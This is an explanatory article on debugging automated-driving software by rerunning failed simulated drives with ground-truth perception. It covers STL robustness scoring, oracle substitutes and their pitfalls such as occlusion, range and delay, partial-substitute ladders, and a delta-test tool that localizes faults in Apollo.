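# Attributing Driving Failures to Perception or Planning by Ground-Truth Replay

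## What does rerunning a failed drive with ground-truth perception test?

Ground-truth replay is a debugging technique for automated driving software. Engineers rerun a simulated drive that failed, usually in a collision, with one change. In the original run, the software that plans the car's path used the output of the car's own sensors and detectors. In the rerun, it uses the true positions and speeds of everything on the road, taken directly from the simulator. If the collision no longer happens, the detectors are the most likely cause; if it happens again, the cause is more likely to be in the rest of the software.

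A crash gives little direct evidence of its cause. When an ordinary program fails, it tends to stop or print an error that points to a line of code, but driving software that has just hit a parked van has usually done neither. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* that faults in these systems mostly appear as wrong behaviour on the road and rarely as exceptions or error messages. In *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) found plenty of work on making these systems fail in tests but very little on what to do after they fail.

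### Modules, messages and the closed loop

Replay needs software that allows the perception output to be replaced with ground truth. Shaw and colleagues distinguish between end-to-end systems, where machine-learning models handle everything from sensor data to steering, and module-based systems, where separate programs each do one part and pass the result on. Baidu's open-source Apollo is module-based and has become the usual test subject for this kind of research.

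Perception first turns camera images and lidar points (distances from a laser scanner) into an object list with the position, size, class, velocity and identity of each nearby object. A single image gives no velocity, so perception links detections of the same object across frames into a track. An object that has just come into view may have a detection but no usable track yet. Prediction adds a likely future path for each object. Planning uses the object list and predicted paths to compute a trajectory for the ego vehicle, the automated vehicle under test. Control turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. A localization module runs alongside these stages and estimates where the ego vehicle is.

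*MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines this chain formally. In its definitions, planning at each moment is a function of the detected objects and their predicted paths, and the planner receives no images. If a pedestrian is missing from the object list, nothing in the planner's inputs shows that the pedestrian is there. Correcting the list in a replay therefore corrects everything the planner gets from perception.

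The modules exchange their results as messages. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) reports that each module in Apollo sends at least 10 messages per second, and some send 100. A test of one or two minutes therefore leaves at least 600 to 1,200 executions of each module to search, any of which might contain the fault. A single planning message can hold over a thousand numbers.

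They also depend on each other, because driving is a closed loop in which the vehicle's actions change what it senses next. If the vehicle brakes half a second earlier, the car ahead stays farther off, covers fewer pixels and returns fewer lidar points, so the next object list is different too. (In an open-loop run, the recorded inputs stay fixed whatever the software does.) Shaw and colleagues single out this feedback as making a root cause much harder to find. A replay in the simulator keeps the loop closed, so the vehicle may take a different path after the swap, and engineers can observe whether it still crashes.

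### How a falsifier scores a drive

The failed drives come from a falsifier, a program that searches for scenarios in which the vehicle violates a stated requirement. It varies whatever the test engineer has left open, such as when a pedestrian steps off the kerb, and simulates each variant. Such tools typically compute how close each run came to a violation and stop once they find one (Khandait, 2025, in *ARCH-COMP 2025*).

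"How close" needs a requirement that a computer can evaluate. The common choice is signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. The rule "stay more than c metres away from everything, the whole time" becomes

G[0,T] ( dist(t) > c )

Here dist(t) is the gap at time t between the ego vehicle's bounding box (the smallest box that encloses it) and the nearest bounding box of anything else. G stands for "globally" and means that the condition must hold at every moment from 0 to T, the end of the run. Wan and colleagues use almost the same formula and treat it as the most important rule, ahead of speed limits and reaching the destination.

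STL also gives each run a number, its robustness, written ρ. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, set out the rules in full, and the ones needed here are short. A simple condition such as dist(t) > c scores dist(t) − c. "Globally" takes the lowest score over the run. So

ρ = (smallest dist(t) during the run) − c

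With c = 1 m, a drive whose smallest gap was 3.2 m scores +2.2, and one whose smallest gap was 0.4 m scores −0.6. The score is positive when the vehicle met the requirement and negative when it did not. The falsifier minimizes this robustness score, ρ, to find drives where it falls below zero. Zheng and colleagues also use ρ to identify when a failure happened. They define the "violation interval" as the stretch of the recording during which ρ stays negative.

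In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) simulated Apollo making a right turn as a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian started, the distance walked before hesitating and the length of the hesitation. Apollo had to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian throughout. It failed to do so in about 26 of the 1,294 simulated drives (2%).

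### Did the violation happen?

Anyone looking for the cause of those 26 apparent failures should first check that they are real. The distance in the formula can come from either the simulator's true states or the vehicle's own object list.

If perception places a phantom cyclist half a metre from the front bumper of a car on an empty road, a score computed from the object list uses dist = 0.5 m. With c = 1 m, this gives ρ = −0.5, so the falsifier records a violation even though nothing came near the car.

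Replay would then make matters worse, because the log would look just like that of a collision that better perception prevented. When engineers swap in the true object list, the phantom disappears from the score's input and ρ turns positive, even if the car drove the identical path both times. A learned classifier that labels runs as dangerous or safe brings a similar risk, since it can mislabel a harmless drive and its label can change for reasons unrelated to distances on the road. In such cases the hazard exists only in the score, and there is no driving failure to attribute, though there may well be a perception bug worth fixing. If the car braked hard for the phantom, that could also be a failure, but of a different requirement, which someone would have to write down and score separately.

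The fix takes almost no extra work because the simulator already holds the true position, heading and size of every object. Testers can recompute ρ from those values and drop the run if the violation disappears. Wang and colleagues use simulator states from the start, computing the minimum bounding-box distance and counting a collision when it reaches zero.

Ground-truth states are not quite enough if the distance measure ignores the car's shape. Fremont and colleagues also took distance from the simulator, but measured it from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre, and its side is only 0.95 m away. A pedestrian 2.4 m from the centre therefore violates the 2.5 m rule whether they are 0.3 m from the bumper or 1.45 m from the side. When the team repeated selected tests on a real track with a pedestrian dummy, some runs broke the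 requirement without being near-collisions. Their table lists a minimum distance of 2.06 m for the one run that hit the dummy.

### Why a crash does not name its cause

Suppose the ego vehicle runs into the back of the car in front, and the crash still counts as a violation after this check. Wan and colleagues list four possible causes, which all look the same from the outside. Perception may have missed the car, or prediction may have failed to forecast that it would brake sharply. Planning may have had a correct prediction and not slowed down for it, or control may have applied the brakes too late.

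Faults in different modules can look much the same, because a fault in one module often surfaces in another. Zheng and colleagues give an example from Apollo's bug history, in which the ego vehicle stayed behind a nearly stationary car despite having enough room to pass. The prediction module had given that car a path that would have obstructed the manoeuvre, so the planner's output was reasonable, even though the planner appeared to be at fault. The mistake was a wrong condition in one filter, inside a prediction module of more than 29,000 lines. Methods that blame whichever module's output looks abnormal are weak on cases like this one, as Zheng and colleagues found when they compared such a method with their own.

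Knowing the scenario also isn't enough to tell whether perception or planning caused a failure. Fremont and colleagues used recorded track data to hypothesize a cause for each of the six runs that violated their requirement. They attributed one failure to perception, one to prediction and four to planning. Two of the six runs were of the same test case. In one, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second and struck it. They attributed the other to planning. In the planning failures, Apollo typically kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking.

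Perception errors are common and most do no harm, so finding one in the log of a crash does not show that it caused the crash. Wang and colleagues took 100 simulated scenarios that a driving system called Pylot had completed normally, and added random errors to the output of one module at a time. When they distorted the detected bounding boxes by up to 10%, an average of 3% of the runs failed. Shifts of up to 0.1 m made 1% of runs fail when applied to the predicted paths and 3% when applied to the planned path. Only the largest errors caused many failures. Boxes up to 50% off throughout the drive made 19% of runs fail, predicted paths up to 1 m off made 45% fail, and planned paths up to 0.5 m off made 31% fail.

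Dreossi and colleagues show the same thing for individual images. They modelled an emergency braking system that relies on radar up to 30 m and on a camera with an image classifier beyond that. With the car travelling at 25 mph and an obstacle 40 m ahead, a misclassified image led to a robustness of −24.60, a clear crash. At 28 mph and 50 m, another candidate error left the robustness at +9.93. They also found an odd misclassification of a car less than 5 m away, which made no difference because the system does not use the classifier at that range.

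Collisions tend to involve several errors at once. Wang and colleagues ran two existing falsifiers on Pylot for six hours each. They could not attribute the failure to a single module in 47 of the 98 collisions that one falsifier found and 190 of the 265 that the other found, typically because more than one module had erred before the impact.

### Same scenario, true object list

Wan and colleagues motivate their method with a 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. By their summary of the official investigation, the software had detected her by 5.2 seconds before the impact but classified her as a static vehicle. At 1.5 seconds, when she was already in the car's lane, it classified her as an unknown static obstacle. Each change of class cleared her tracking history, which made the predicted path wrong. The system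 recognised an emergency with 1.2 seconds left. Even with this record, one can argue about whether the fault lay in the classification, in a prediction module that could not cope with it, or in a planner unprepared for people who cross away from a pedestrian crossing. Wan and colleagues propose posing what-if questions and running them, such as what would have happened if perception had not misclassified her.

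In a simulator, an engineer can rerun the failed drive with ground-truth perception. The scenario stays the same, with the same starting positions, scripted road users, and prediction, planning and control code. Because the modules after perception can't function without its messages, a stand-in called the oracle substitute publishes an object list filled from the simulator's true state. Exactly what belongs in that list is less obvious than it sounds. The engineer scores the new run on true states, as before, and checks whether the violation recurs.

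Dreossi and colleagues used an early form of this idea in a braking study. They replaced the image classifier with an imaginary one that is always right, then mapped which combinations of starting speed and distance still ended in a crash. No improvement to the classifier could prevent those crashes, so its errors could matter only in the remaining combinations.

A small worked case shows what the comparison looks like. The ego vehicle drives at speed v towards a stationary car in its lane. Let d be the distance at which a stable track of that car exists, so that the planner has something to act on. The planner does not brake on the instant; it waits for a time τ, for example to make sure that the track is not a glitch. Then the vehicle brakes with deceleration a. During the wait it covers v·τ, and while braking it covers v²/(2a). It crashes if the two together exceed the distance available:

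v·τ + v²/(2a) > d

With v = 15 m/s (54 km/h), a = 6 m/s² and τ = 1 s, the vehicle travels 15 m during the wait and 225/12 = 18.75 m while braking, so it needs 33.75 m to stop. In the failed drive, perception did not have a stable track until d = 30 m. The vehicle is therefore 3.75 m short and hits the stationary car at about 6.7 m/s (24 km/h).

In the replay, the true object list contains the stationary car, with its velocity of zero, from d = 60 m. Speed, brakes and waiting time are unchanged. The vehicle again needs 33.75 m to stop, so it stops 26.25 m from the car. Under the requirement dist(t) > 1 m, robustness rises from −1 to +25.25.

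Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran this test on a physical car in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They drove a small robotic car around an indoor track with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. The car found obstacles by grouping lidar points into clusters, and a separate planner steered around them. It failed in four of eight runs, colliding twice and leaving the lane twice. They then bypassed the lidar clustering and gave the planner the true obstacle positions from a motion-capture system in the room. All eight runs succeeded, which they took as "confirming perception as the failure source".

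In the worked case, most engineers would title the ticket "perception failed" and send it to the perception team, because the rerun changed only the perception input and the crash didn't happen.

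## What counts as perfect perception in the rerun?

In that rerun, the stationary car was on the object list from 60 m away. The designer of the oracle substitute chose that distance, and the verdict depends on it. If a parked van had hidden the stationary car until the ego vehicle was 32 m away, no onboard sensor could have detected it sooner. A list limited to visible objects would then give d = 32 m. The vehicle needs 33.75 m to stop, so it would still crash, at about 4.6 m/s, and the engineer would look for the fault outside perception. With an unfiltered list, d would be 60 m again, the vehicle would stop in time, and the failure would be assigned to the perception team.

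### Stand-ins for each module

Perception is the easiest module to replace because the simulator already has the ground truth. LGSVL's *Modular Testing* describes how this older simulator does it for Apollo. A "3D Ground Truth" sensor lists every object within 100 m and publishes the list ten times a second on the channel that Apollo's own perception normally uses. Besides the usual object-list fields, each entry has a heading, an acceleration and a tracking time, which is how long the object has been detected. A second sensor sends Apollo the true state of the traffic lights in a separate message. Engineers leave Apollo's perception modules off and start the rest as usual.

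For Autoware, the other large open-source driving system, the company TIER IV maintains a tool called scenario_simulator_v2. TIER IV's *Configuring Perception Topics* explains that the tool skips sensing and perception and sends the object list straight to planning. Autoware's developers use it for their planning tests, according to their *Planning Evaluation Using Scenarios*. For CARLA, a widely used research simulator, a package listed on ROS Index publishes the true bounding box of every vehicle and pedestrian.

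Wan and colleagues also built substitutes for localization, prediction and control. For localization, they use the ego vehicle's true position from the simulator. For prediction, they copy each road user's future path from the scenario script. For control, they borrow a technique from Apollo that skips steering and brake commands and moves the car directly to the next position on its planned trajectory.

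All three can mislead. Localization is the least obvious because it can cause trouble even when it isn't replaced. LGSVL's list gives true object positions in map coordinates. Suppose the localization module places the ego vehicle half a metre too far back. Real perception measures the gap from the vehicle and adds the vehicle's estimated position, so the mistake cancels when the planner calculates the gap. With the true list, the object positions are right but the ego vehicle's position is still wrong, so the planner calculates a gap that is half a metre too large. The original drive did not have this error in the gap, and if the vehicle now hits something, the collision will be wrongly attributed to planning. Shifting the true list by the localization error fixes this. Replacing localization as well also fixes it, but if a hazard then disappears, either perception or localization could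 have caused it.

The prediction substitute includes what other road users will do in the future. If the script makes the car in front brake hard in two seconds, the copied path already includes the braking, and the planner slows down before there is anything to see. The hazard disappears, and the prediction module looks faulty for missing something that nobody could have predicted. Copying also assumes that other road users ignore the ego vehicle. If they react to it, their true future depends on the ego vehicle's plan, which depends on the prediction, so there is no fixed path to copy.

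If the rerun simulates perfect control by moving the car directly along its planned trajectory, the car can follow plans that its tyres could not. For example, if the planner asks for braking at 12 m/s² on a wet road, the simulated car brakes at that rate and avoids the crash. The failure is then attributed to control, even though no controller could have carried out the plan.

### What goes on the list

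Perception involves more choices, most of which already have a default. The table compares the default or sample settings of the LGSVL sensor, TIER IV's simulator and a node documented in Autoware's *dummy_perception_publisher*.

| | LGSVL sensor | TIER IV simulator | Autoware dummy node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 100 m | 300 m | 100 m |
| Objects behind others | listed | left out | ray tracing on |
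| Detections dropped at random | none | none | 20% |
| Added delay | no setting | 0 s | no setting |

So an engineer who runs the Autoware node with its default settings, believing it to be an oracle, is testing the planner with a detector that misses one detection in five. TIER IV's *Parameters* describes a newer way to set the range, the delay and the treatment of hidden objects, but the simulator ignores those values unless another parameter, off by default, is turned on to override the old ones. It's worth logging the object list that the planner received.

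#### Hidden objects

An unfiltered list gives the planner knowledge that no sensor could have. The typical false verdict is that perception failed when, as in the van example, it had no sensor data to work from. The same problem arises in training driving models. Developers often build an "expert" driver that reads the simulator's true state, then train a "student" to copy it using only cameras and lidar. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) point out that such experts react to road users the student can't see. They limited their expert to objects in the student's camera view, allowing for each object's size, the weather and the time of day, and made it more cautious where perception would be uncertain. On a benchmark of routes about 2 km long, the same student model scored 34.1 out of 100 after training on the new expert's driving, up from 22.5. The expert's score stayed at 73.

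The change combined several restrictions, so the gain is not all due to visibility. Imitation is also a different task from debugging. But the result is decent evidence that a planner given unfiltered ground truth behaves in ways that sensor data can't support, and that limiting the list doesn't have to make the planner itself drive worse on average.

A filter can also be too strict. If it checks only whether the centre of each object is in view, it removes a pedestrian whose upper body shows above a parked car's bonnet. The hazard then persists in the rerun and is blamed on planning, although a good detector would have seen the pedestrian.

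#### Range

If the vehicle approaches the same stationary car on a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with the same braking and one-second wait, it needs 30 + 900/12 = 105 m to stop. It hits the car at nearly 8 m/s if the true list of objects extends only 100 m, but stops comfortably if the list extends 300 m. Both ranges appear in the table above.

The real sensors determine which verdict is wrong. If they can reach 150 m and the detector was late, using the 100 m list wrongly rules out perception as the cause. If they reach only 90 m, using the 300 m list wrongly attributes the failure to perception, when the real mistake was driving that fast with those sensors. The rerun should therefore use the actual sensors' range in the weather of the failed drive.

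#### Delay and frame rate

Real perception takes time. At 15 m/s, the vehicle travels 3 m during a 0.2 s delay, so in the original example it needs 36.75 m to stop instead of 33.75 m. If a stable track forms when the car is 35 m away, the vehicle crashes. If the same track arrives with no delay, the vehicle stops 1.25 m short of the car, even though the track is no more accurate. An engineer who reads this as a detection failure may spend weeks retraining the detector when the fix was a faster computer. TIER IV calls its default "unrealistically fast" and offers a setting to add the delay back.

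*Pylot* (2021), which introduced the driving system of the same name, treats it as basic that whether a module is good enough depends on both its accuracy and the running time of the whole system. Frame rate matters in a similar way. At ten object lists a second, the newest list can be 0.1 s old before the next arrives, and a car moving at 15 m/s travels another 1.5 m in that time. If the real detector managed only five lists a second under load, a substitute that supplies ten is an improvement even if its boxes are no more accurate.

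Switching off perception may also affect the rerun indirectly by letting the other modules run faster, because perception takes a lot of computation. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) had the reverse problem in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. Their measurements slowed Apollo's neural networks so much that, at normal speed, Apollo would have dropped sensor frames and produced wrong detections, so they slowed the simulator to a fifth of real time. For a replay, the obvious precaution is to leave the real perception running and discard its output.

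#### Velocities and identities

A ground-truth object list gives an object's velocity in the first frame, which no tracker can do. If each measured position is off by about 0.1 m and frames are 0.1 s apart, the velocity computed from two frames is off by about √2 × 0.1 m / 0.1 s ≈ 1.4 m/s, which is about walking speed. The tracker therefore needs several frames to tell whether someone at the kerb is walking or standing still. Ground truth removes that wait, so the rerun can attribute a failure to perception even when the tracker was working as well as any tracker could.

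Exact velocities can also cause a planner to fail the rerun. Nguyen and colleagues note that experts with noise-free speeds and accelerations plan with minimal safety margins. Under a requirement such as dist(t) > 1 m, a planner that leaves a smaller margin because its inputs are exact could violate the requirement in the rerun for a reason unrelated to the original failure.

Object identities matter because velocity estimates depend on them. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, gave Apollo perfect boxes for a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame, but made it lose the track with a set probability, so the same pedestrian could return as a new object. Safety fell as that probability rose. Near 0.5, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's velocity, did not predict the crossing and did not brake.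 When Apollo was following a car on a straight road, frequent short dropouts were easier to handle, presumably because an obstacle already in the lane is in the way whatever its velocity.

A substitute that accidentally assigns a new identity in every frame would recreate this failure with otherwise perfect data, and the failure would be wrongly attributed to planning. The tracking-time field needs the same care. If the planner times its one-second wait by checking how long a track has existed, it will skip the wait when the list reports 20 s for a car that has just come into view. In the worked case, that cuts the distance needed from 33.75 m to 18.75 m.

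#### Classes and missing objects

LGSVL's type field has only two values for Apollo, vehicle and pedestrian, so a cyclist has to be entered as one or the other. If the planner leaves extra room for cyclists, labelling them as vehicles will make it pass too close, and the hazard will persist because there is no cyclist label. The case of the woman pushing a bicycle across the road in Tempe shows that the "true" class can itself be a judgement. Labelling her a pedestrian from the first frame would fix a classification in the rerun that the real software kept changing.

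The LGSVL and CARLA lists cover vehicles and pedestrians, so they omit a fallen crate, a deer or a traffic cone that exists only as scenery. A real lidar might well have detected the object, but in the rerun the planner drives into it, and the method attributes the failure to planning. If the score uses the same list to compute distances, the collision won't count and the rerun will look like a success.

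Wan and colleagues found that no change to the detected objects could make Apollo leave its lane and hit a kerb or road divider, because Apollo locates the lane from the stored map and its own estimated position. For that kind of crash, localization is the module to replace first.

### A ladder of partial substitutes

A full true list corrects missed objects, bad boxes, lost tracks, delay and occlusion all at once. If the hazard disappears, any of them could have been responsible. Engineers can narrow this down by correcting less at a time:

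1. True boxes with real tracking. The tracker receives the correct position and size of every object the sensors could see, and has to link them up itself. If the hazard disappears, better detection would have been enough.
2. Real detections with perfect tracking. Each real detection gets the identity and velocity of the true object it matches. Missed objects stay missing and phantoms stay in. If the hazard disappears, better tracking would have been enough.
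3. A true list limited to visible objects. Boxes, identities and velocities are all correct. If only this works, the failure needed both detection and tracking to improve.
4. The full true list. If the hazard disappears only here, no improvement in detection or tracking could have prevented it. Another sensor position might have, or a planner that slows down where it can't see.

Neither of the first two rungs includes the other. The first three should all keep the real range, delay and frame rate, which engineers can then correct in separate reruns. Autoware already has some of the software for this, since its dummy node publishes detections on one channel and true tracked objects on another.

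In the worked case, either perfect tracking or true boxes would prevent the failure. Suppose the parked van hides the stationary car until 45 m. The detector picks it up at 40 m, but the detections flicker, and the tracker does not settle until 30 m. With perfect tracking, the planner has a track of the car at 40 m and stops with 6.25 m to spare. With true boxes, if the tracker needs half a second of steady input, or 7.5 m of travel, the track exists at 37.5 m and the vehicle again stops in time. "The detector flickers" and "the tracker can't cope with flicker" are both fair descriptions of this failure, and a team could reasonably fix whichever is cheaper.

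If the van hides the car until 32 m instead, the first three rungs end in a crash and only the fourth avoids it. The single unfiltered rerun gave the wrong result in this case.

A hazard that disappears on one rung of the ladder can return on a higher one, because a vehicle with better perception drives differently and may reach the next junction at a worse moment. Engineers should therefore run every rung, even after the hazard has disappeared on one.

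### Swapping in another real module

If an ideal module prevents the crash, the crash was avoidable with perfect information, though it may not be possible to build such a module. Substituting a different real detector is a more practical test. If that detector prevents the crash using the same simulated camera images, better detection was possible with those sensors.

Modular software makes such swaps fairly easy. Pylot's documentation lists three trained obstacle detectors to choose from, and separate options for a perfect detector and for obstacles taken directly from the simulator. In Autoware, a replacement needs to produce the same messages and offer the same services as the module it replaces, according to Autoware's *An example procedure for adding and evaluating a new node*.

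The result is hard to interpret, though, because two detectors differ in speed, accuracy and which frames they get wrong. The second may have avoided this crash by luck and may cause others. If the car still crashes with the second detector, the first may still be at fault, since both may have learned from similar data and share the same weakness.

Planners can be swapped in the same way, with perception held fixed. This is harder because a new planner takes the vehicle to different positions, where the real detector would produce different output. TIER IV's *Evaluate Perception Reproducer* describes a partial solution that plays back recorded object lists while the vehicle drives in closed loop, choosing which list to publish by the vehicle's current position instead of the time. This works while the vehicle stays close to the recorded route. If the new planner steers it into the next lane,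 the recording has no measurements taken from there.

### Why planning has no oracle

Perfect perception can be copied from facts such as the pedestrian's position and speed. Planning has no single correct answer to copy, because braking, changing lanes or slowing slightly to let the pedestrian pass may all be fine. Wan and colleagues add that they know of no planning algorithm guaranteed to find the best solution in the time available, and that anyone who had one would not need to debug planning. Their tool therefore attributes failures to planning by elimination, after replacing the other modules.

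Even a good planner with true data is imperfect, as the two expert drivers in *LEAD* show. Both are hand-written planners tuned for the simulator. The older one completed 92.3% of a set of short test routes without an infraction, and the newer one 96.6%. On the 2 km routes, both scored 73 out of 100. If one of them served as the "planning oracle" and also crashed, the engineer could not conclude that the crash was unavoidable.

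A reference planner can show that a collision was avoidable. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) tested for this in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*. They ran a simple speed-control planner through simulated junctions, among other cars whose driving styles came from reinforcement learning. The planner always had the true state of every car, so perception errors could not have caused the collisions. After each collision, they rewound the simulation by two seconds, based on human reaction times, and resumed it with a modified planner.

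An optimizer first tried 100 combinations of three of the planner's settings, which governed how it braked and how wide an angle it checked for other cars. If none of them avoided the collision, a "greedy-safe" policy replaced the planner. At every step, this policy sampled 30 random actions and took the one that a neural network rated least likely to end in a crash.

The 60,000 runs produced 511 collisions. New settings avoided 241 of them, and the greedy-safe policy avoided another 136. Nishiyama and colleagues classed the remaining 134, just over a quarter, as unavoidable. In some of these, another car had left its course and driven aggressively towards the ego vehicle. The proportions depended heavily on the traffic. With varied driving styles, 15 of 153 collisions were unavoidable at one junction and 80 of 235 at the other.

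"Avoidable" is the stronger of the two labels because one successful rerun proves that a safe path existed. A failed search proves only that these two methods did not find one. Even the successful settings are chosen in hindsight, and they may cause other crashes. In one case the planner braked for a car that had stopped at a corner, then accelerated again and hit the car because the angle the planner checked was too narrow. A wider angle would have prevented that crash, but Nishiyama and colleagues warn that it could change the planner's behaviour elsewhere.

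The length of the rewind also affects which crashes count as avoidable. The simulated cars had a top speed of 2 m/s and could brake at 1 m/s², so they could stop from top speed in exactly two seconds. A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs 2.5 seconds. A planner that drove too fast into a blind junction might have made its mistake five seconds before the crash, and a two-second rewind would classify that crash as unavoidable.

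The same check changes the interpretation of the original worked case. If the faulty perception stays in place, with its stable track at 30 m, but a planner that brakes at once replaces the original, the vehicle needs 18.75 m to stop and ends up 11.25 m short of the stationary car. A quicker planner therefore prevents the crash without any change to perception, just as a true object list did, although that planner would also brake for every phantom.

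## How does an automated tool trace a failure to one module and one message?

Wan and colleagues built a tool for Apollo that takes a failed scenario, runs the replays automatically, and reports one module, plus one message from that module for a developer to inspect first. Because the tool reports only one module, it needs a rule for choosing between perception and planning when either a true object list or a quicker planner would prevent the crash.

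### The delta test

The tool applies the but-for test, under which X is a cause of Y if Y would not have happened without X. Programmers already use this test on program inputs by deleting part of the input, running the program again and checking whether it still fails. In driving software, deleting a message would leave the next module without the input it needs to run, so Wan and colleagues replace the original message with an ideal one.

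They call each such rerun a delta test. For a set of messages S,

dtest(S) = pass, if the violation disappears when ideal messages replace those in S

dtest(S) = fail, if the violation still happens

The set can hold a single message or everything that several modules sent during the drive. If it is empty, the rerun changes nothing and the original violation should happen again, so dtest(∅) = fail. (This is an assumption too, since simulators don't always repeat a run exactly.)

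A module can be the cause of a failure only if replacing all of its messages makes the run pass. Wan and colleagues call this condition necessary. It isn't sufficient, because several modules may meet it in the same failure.

### From five modules to one

Planning has no ideal substitute, so the tool deals with it first, by elimination:

1. Replace perception, prediction, control and localization with their substitutes, and leave planning as it is. If the violation still happens, report planning and stop.
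2. Otherwise, put the real modules back and replace perception alone. If the violation disappears, report perception and stop.
3. Do the same for prediction, then control, then localization, and report the first one whose replacement removes the violation.

In the worked case, step 1 gives the planner a track of the stationary car at 60 m. The vehicle stops in time, so the tool rules out planning. The vehicle also stops in time in step 2, so the tool reports perception as the cause after two reruns, without trying a quicker planner. The tool attributes a failure to planning only when the planner fails with perfect information and perfect control of the car, so it never reports a planner whose only weakness is handling ordinary perception errors badly.

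The paper is inconsistent about which modules step 1 replaces. According to the prose, it replaces every module except planning. The formula beside it lists localization, prediction and then localization again, while the pseudocode lists prediction, localization and control. Neither list includes perception. *Demo*, a one-page description of the same tool by Wan, Huai and colleagues, shows all four modules replaced, and the program presumably does the same. If step 1 kept the real perception module, a missed pedestrian could still cause the collision, and the tool would wrongly report planning as the cause. The tool made no such mistake in its tests.

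Those tests don't fully settle which module failed, though, because the prediction substitute takes its paths from the scenario script. It may therefore supply the missing pedestrian even if perception didn't detect them. Replacing prediction alone would then also remove a hazard caused by a perception fault, and the tool would identify the right module only because it tries replacing perception first.

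### From one module to one message

A module can send hundreds of messages during a drive, so "perception" is still a vague answer. For every module except planning, the tool looks for the last moment from which correct output would still have averted the violation. If the module sent messages m(1) to m(n), the tool reports the message m(i) for which

dtest({m(i), …, m(n)}) = pass

dtest({m(i+1), …, m(n)}) = fail

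So perfect output from m(i) onwards prevents the violation, and starting one message later is too late.

Trying every starting point for the correction could take hundreds of reruns, so the tool uses binary search. It begins with an interval where the rerun passes if the correction starts at the early end and fails if it starts at the late end. It tests the midpoint, keeps the half in which the result changes, and repeats. About ten reruns are enough for 1,000 messages if starting the correction earlier never makes the outcome worse.

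In the worked case, the vehicle travels at 15 m/s and receives ten object lists a second, so a new list arrives every 1.5 m, at 60 m, 58.5 m and so on. Switching to true lists at 60 m prevents the crash, but switching at 30 m does not, because the vehicle needs 33.75 m to stop. The tool tries 45 m (pass), 37.5 m (pass), 34.5 m (pass) and 33 m (fail), and reports the list sent at 34.5 m because it is the last one at which switching prevents the crash.

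That message marks a deadline, but the fault began earlier. Perception had failed to produce a stable track since 60 m, and the list it sent at 34.5 m may have been no worse than the one before. The deadline also depends on the planner. If the planner waited 1.5 s instead of 1 s, the vehicle would need 41.25 m, and the tool would report the list sent at 42 m for the same perception fault.

Wan and colleagues chose the last useful message because perception and prediction often do poorly at long range and only need to improve in time. That message is therefore a sensible place to start reading a log. They also suggest retraining a model on the reported message with the correct output attached. Doing only that seems less wise, because in this example it would add one view of the stationary car and ignore the 17 earlier ones.

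For planning, the tool picks the first bad message instead of the last useful one. Once an obstacle is closer than the emergency braking distance, no safe trajectory exists, so later plans may be bad only because earlier ones were. This step needs no further reruns because each planning message contains the vehicle's intended path, which the tool can check directly against the driving rules.

### Matching messages between runs

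Suppose the search has to start the correction at the 180th object list. In the rerun, the 180th list comes at a slightly different time and place, because two runs of the same scenario never match message for message. The tool therefore groups messages by the state of the ego vehicle when it sent them:

state = (position / p_unit, velocity / v_unit, acceleration / a_unit), with each value rounded down

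The tool treats messages with the same state as equivalent. In Wan and colleagues' example, one run produces a planning message at position (3 m, 1 m) and another run produces one at (3.1 m, 1.05 m), with the same velocity and acceleration. If p_unit is 0.2 m, both positions become (15, 5), so the two messages are equivalent.

At 15 m/s, the car travels 1.5 m between object lists, so a given 0.2 m unit of road contains a list in only about one run in seven or eight. When the rerun has no message with the right state, the tool uses the one with the most similar state. A larger unit gives more matches but groups messages that may have had different inputs.

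The state also leaves out other road users. If the vehicle waits at a junction for ten seconds, all 100 object lists from that wait share one state, regardless of what pedestrians did.

### Results on 47 failures

Wan and colleagues tested the tool on Apollo 7.0 in the LGSVL simulator, starting with real bugs. They filtered 9,711 merged pull requests (code changes that a project has accepted) for words such as "collision", then tried to work out by hand a scenario that would trigger each bug, and succeeded for six. They took two more from PlanFuzz, an earlier tool that finds situations in which a planner needlessly gets stuck or gives up. Seven of the eight bugs were in planning and one was in perception. Only two caused collisions; the others included speeding and failing to stop at the destination.

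Because eight bugs is a small sample, the team also created 39 failures. They took five types of collision from US crash reports: with a pedestrian, a car in front, a static object in the road, a parked car, and a kerb or road divider. Then they altered the output messages of one module at a time to make Apollo crash, for example by deleting a detected object or shifting it sideways. The table gives the results, with counts derived from Wan and colleagues' published list of faults.

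| Module with the injected fault | Cases | Right module | Right message | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17.2 min |
| Prediction | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15.1 min |
| Planning | 11 | 11 | 11 | 2.7 min |
| Control | 5 | 5 | 4 | 20.3 min |
| Localization | 1 | 1 | 1 | 19.6 min |

On the real bugs, the tool found the right module and the right message every time. It missed once in 47 cases, on a message from the control module, so the 80% success rate reported for control means four out of five. In that case, the rerun never passed through some of the vehicle states of the original drive, and the tool reported a message less than a second away from the faulty ones.

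Wan and colleagues report that the tool needs at most about 21 minutes per case, whereas an experienced researcher on the team often spent half a day or a day on one recording. The tool's time is consistent with the number of reruns it needs, at one to two minutes each. A perception fault takes two reruns to find the module and about ten to find the message, while a planning fault takes only one rerun.

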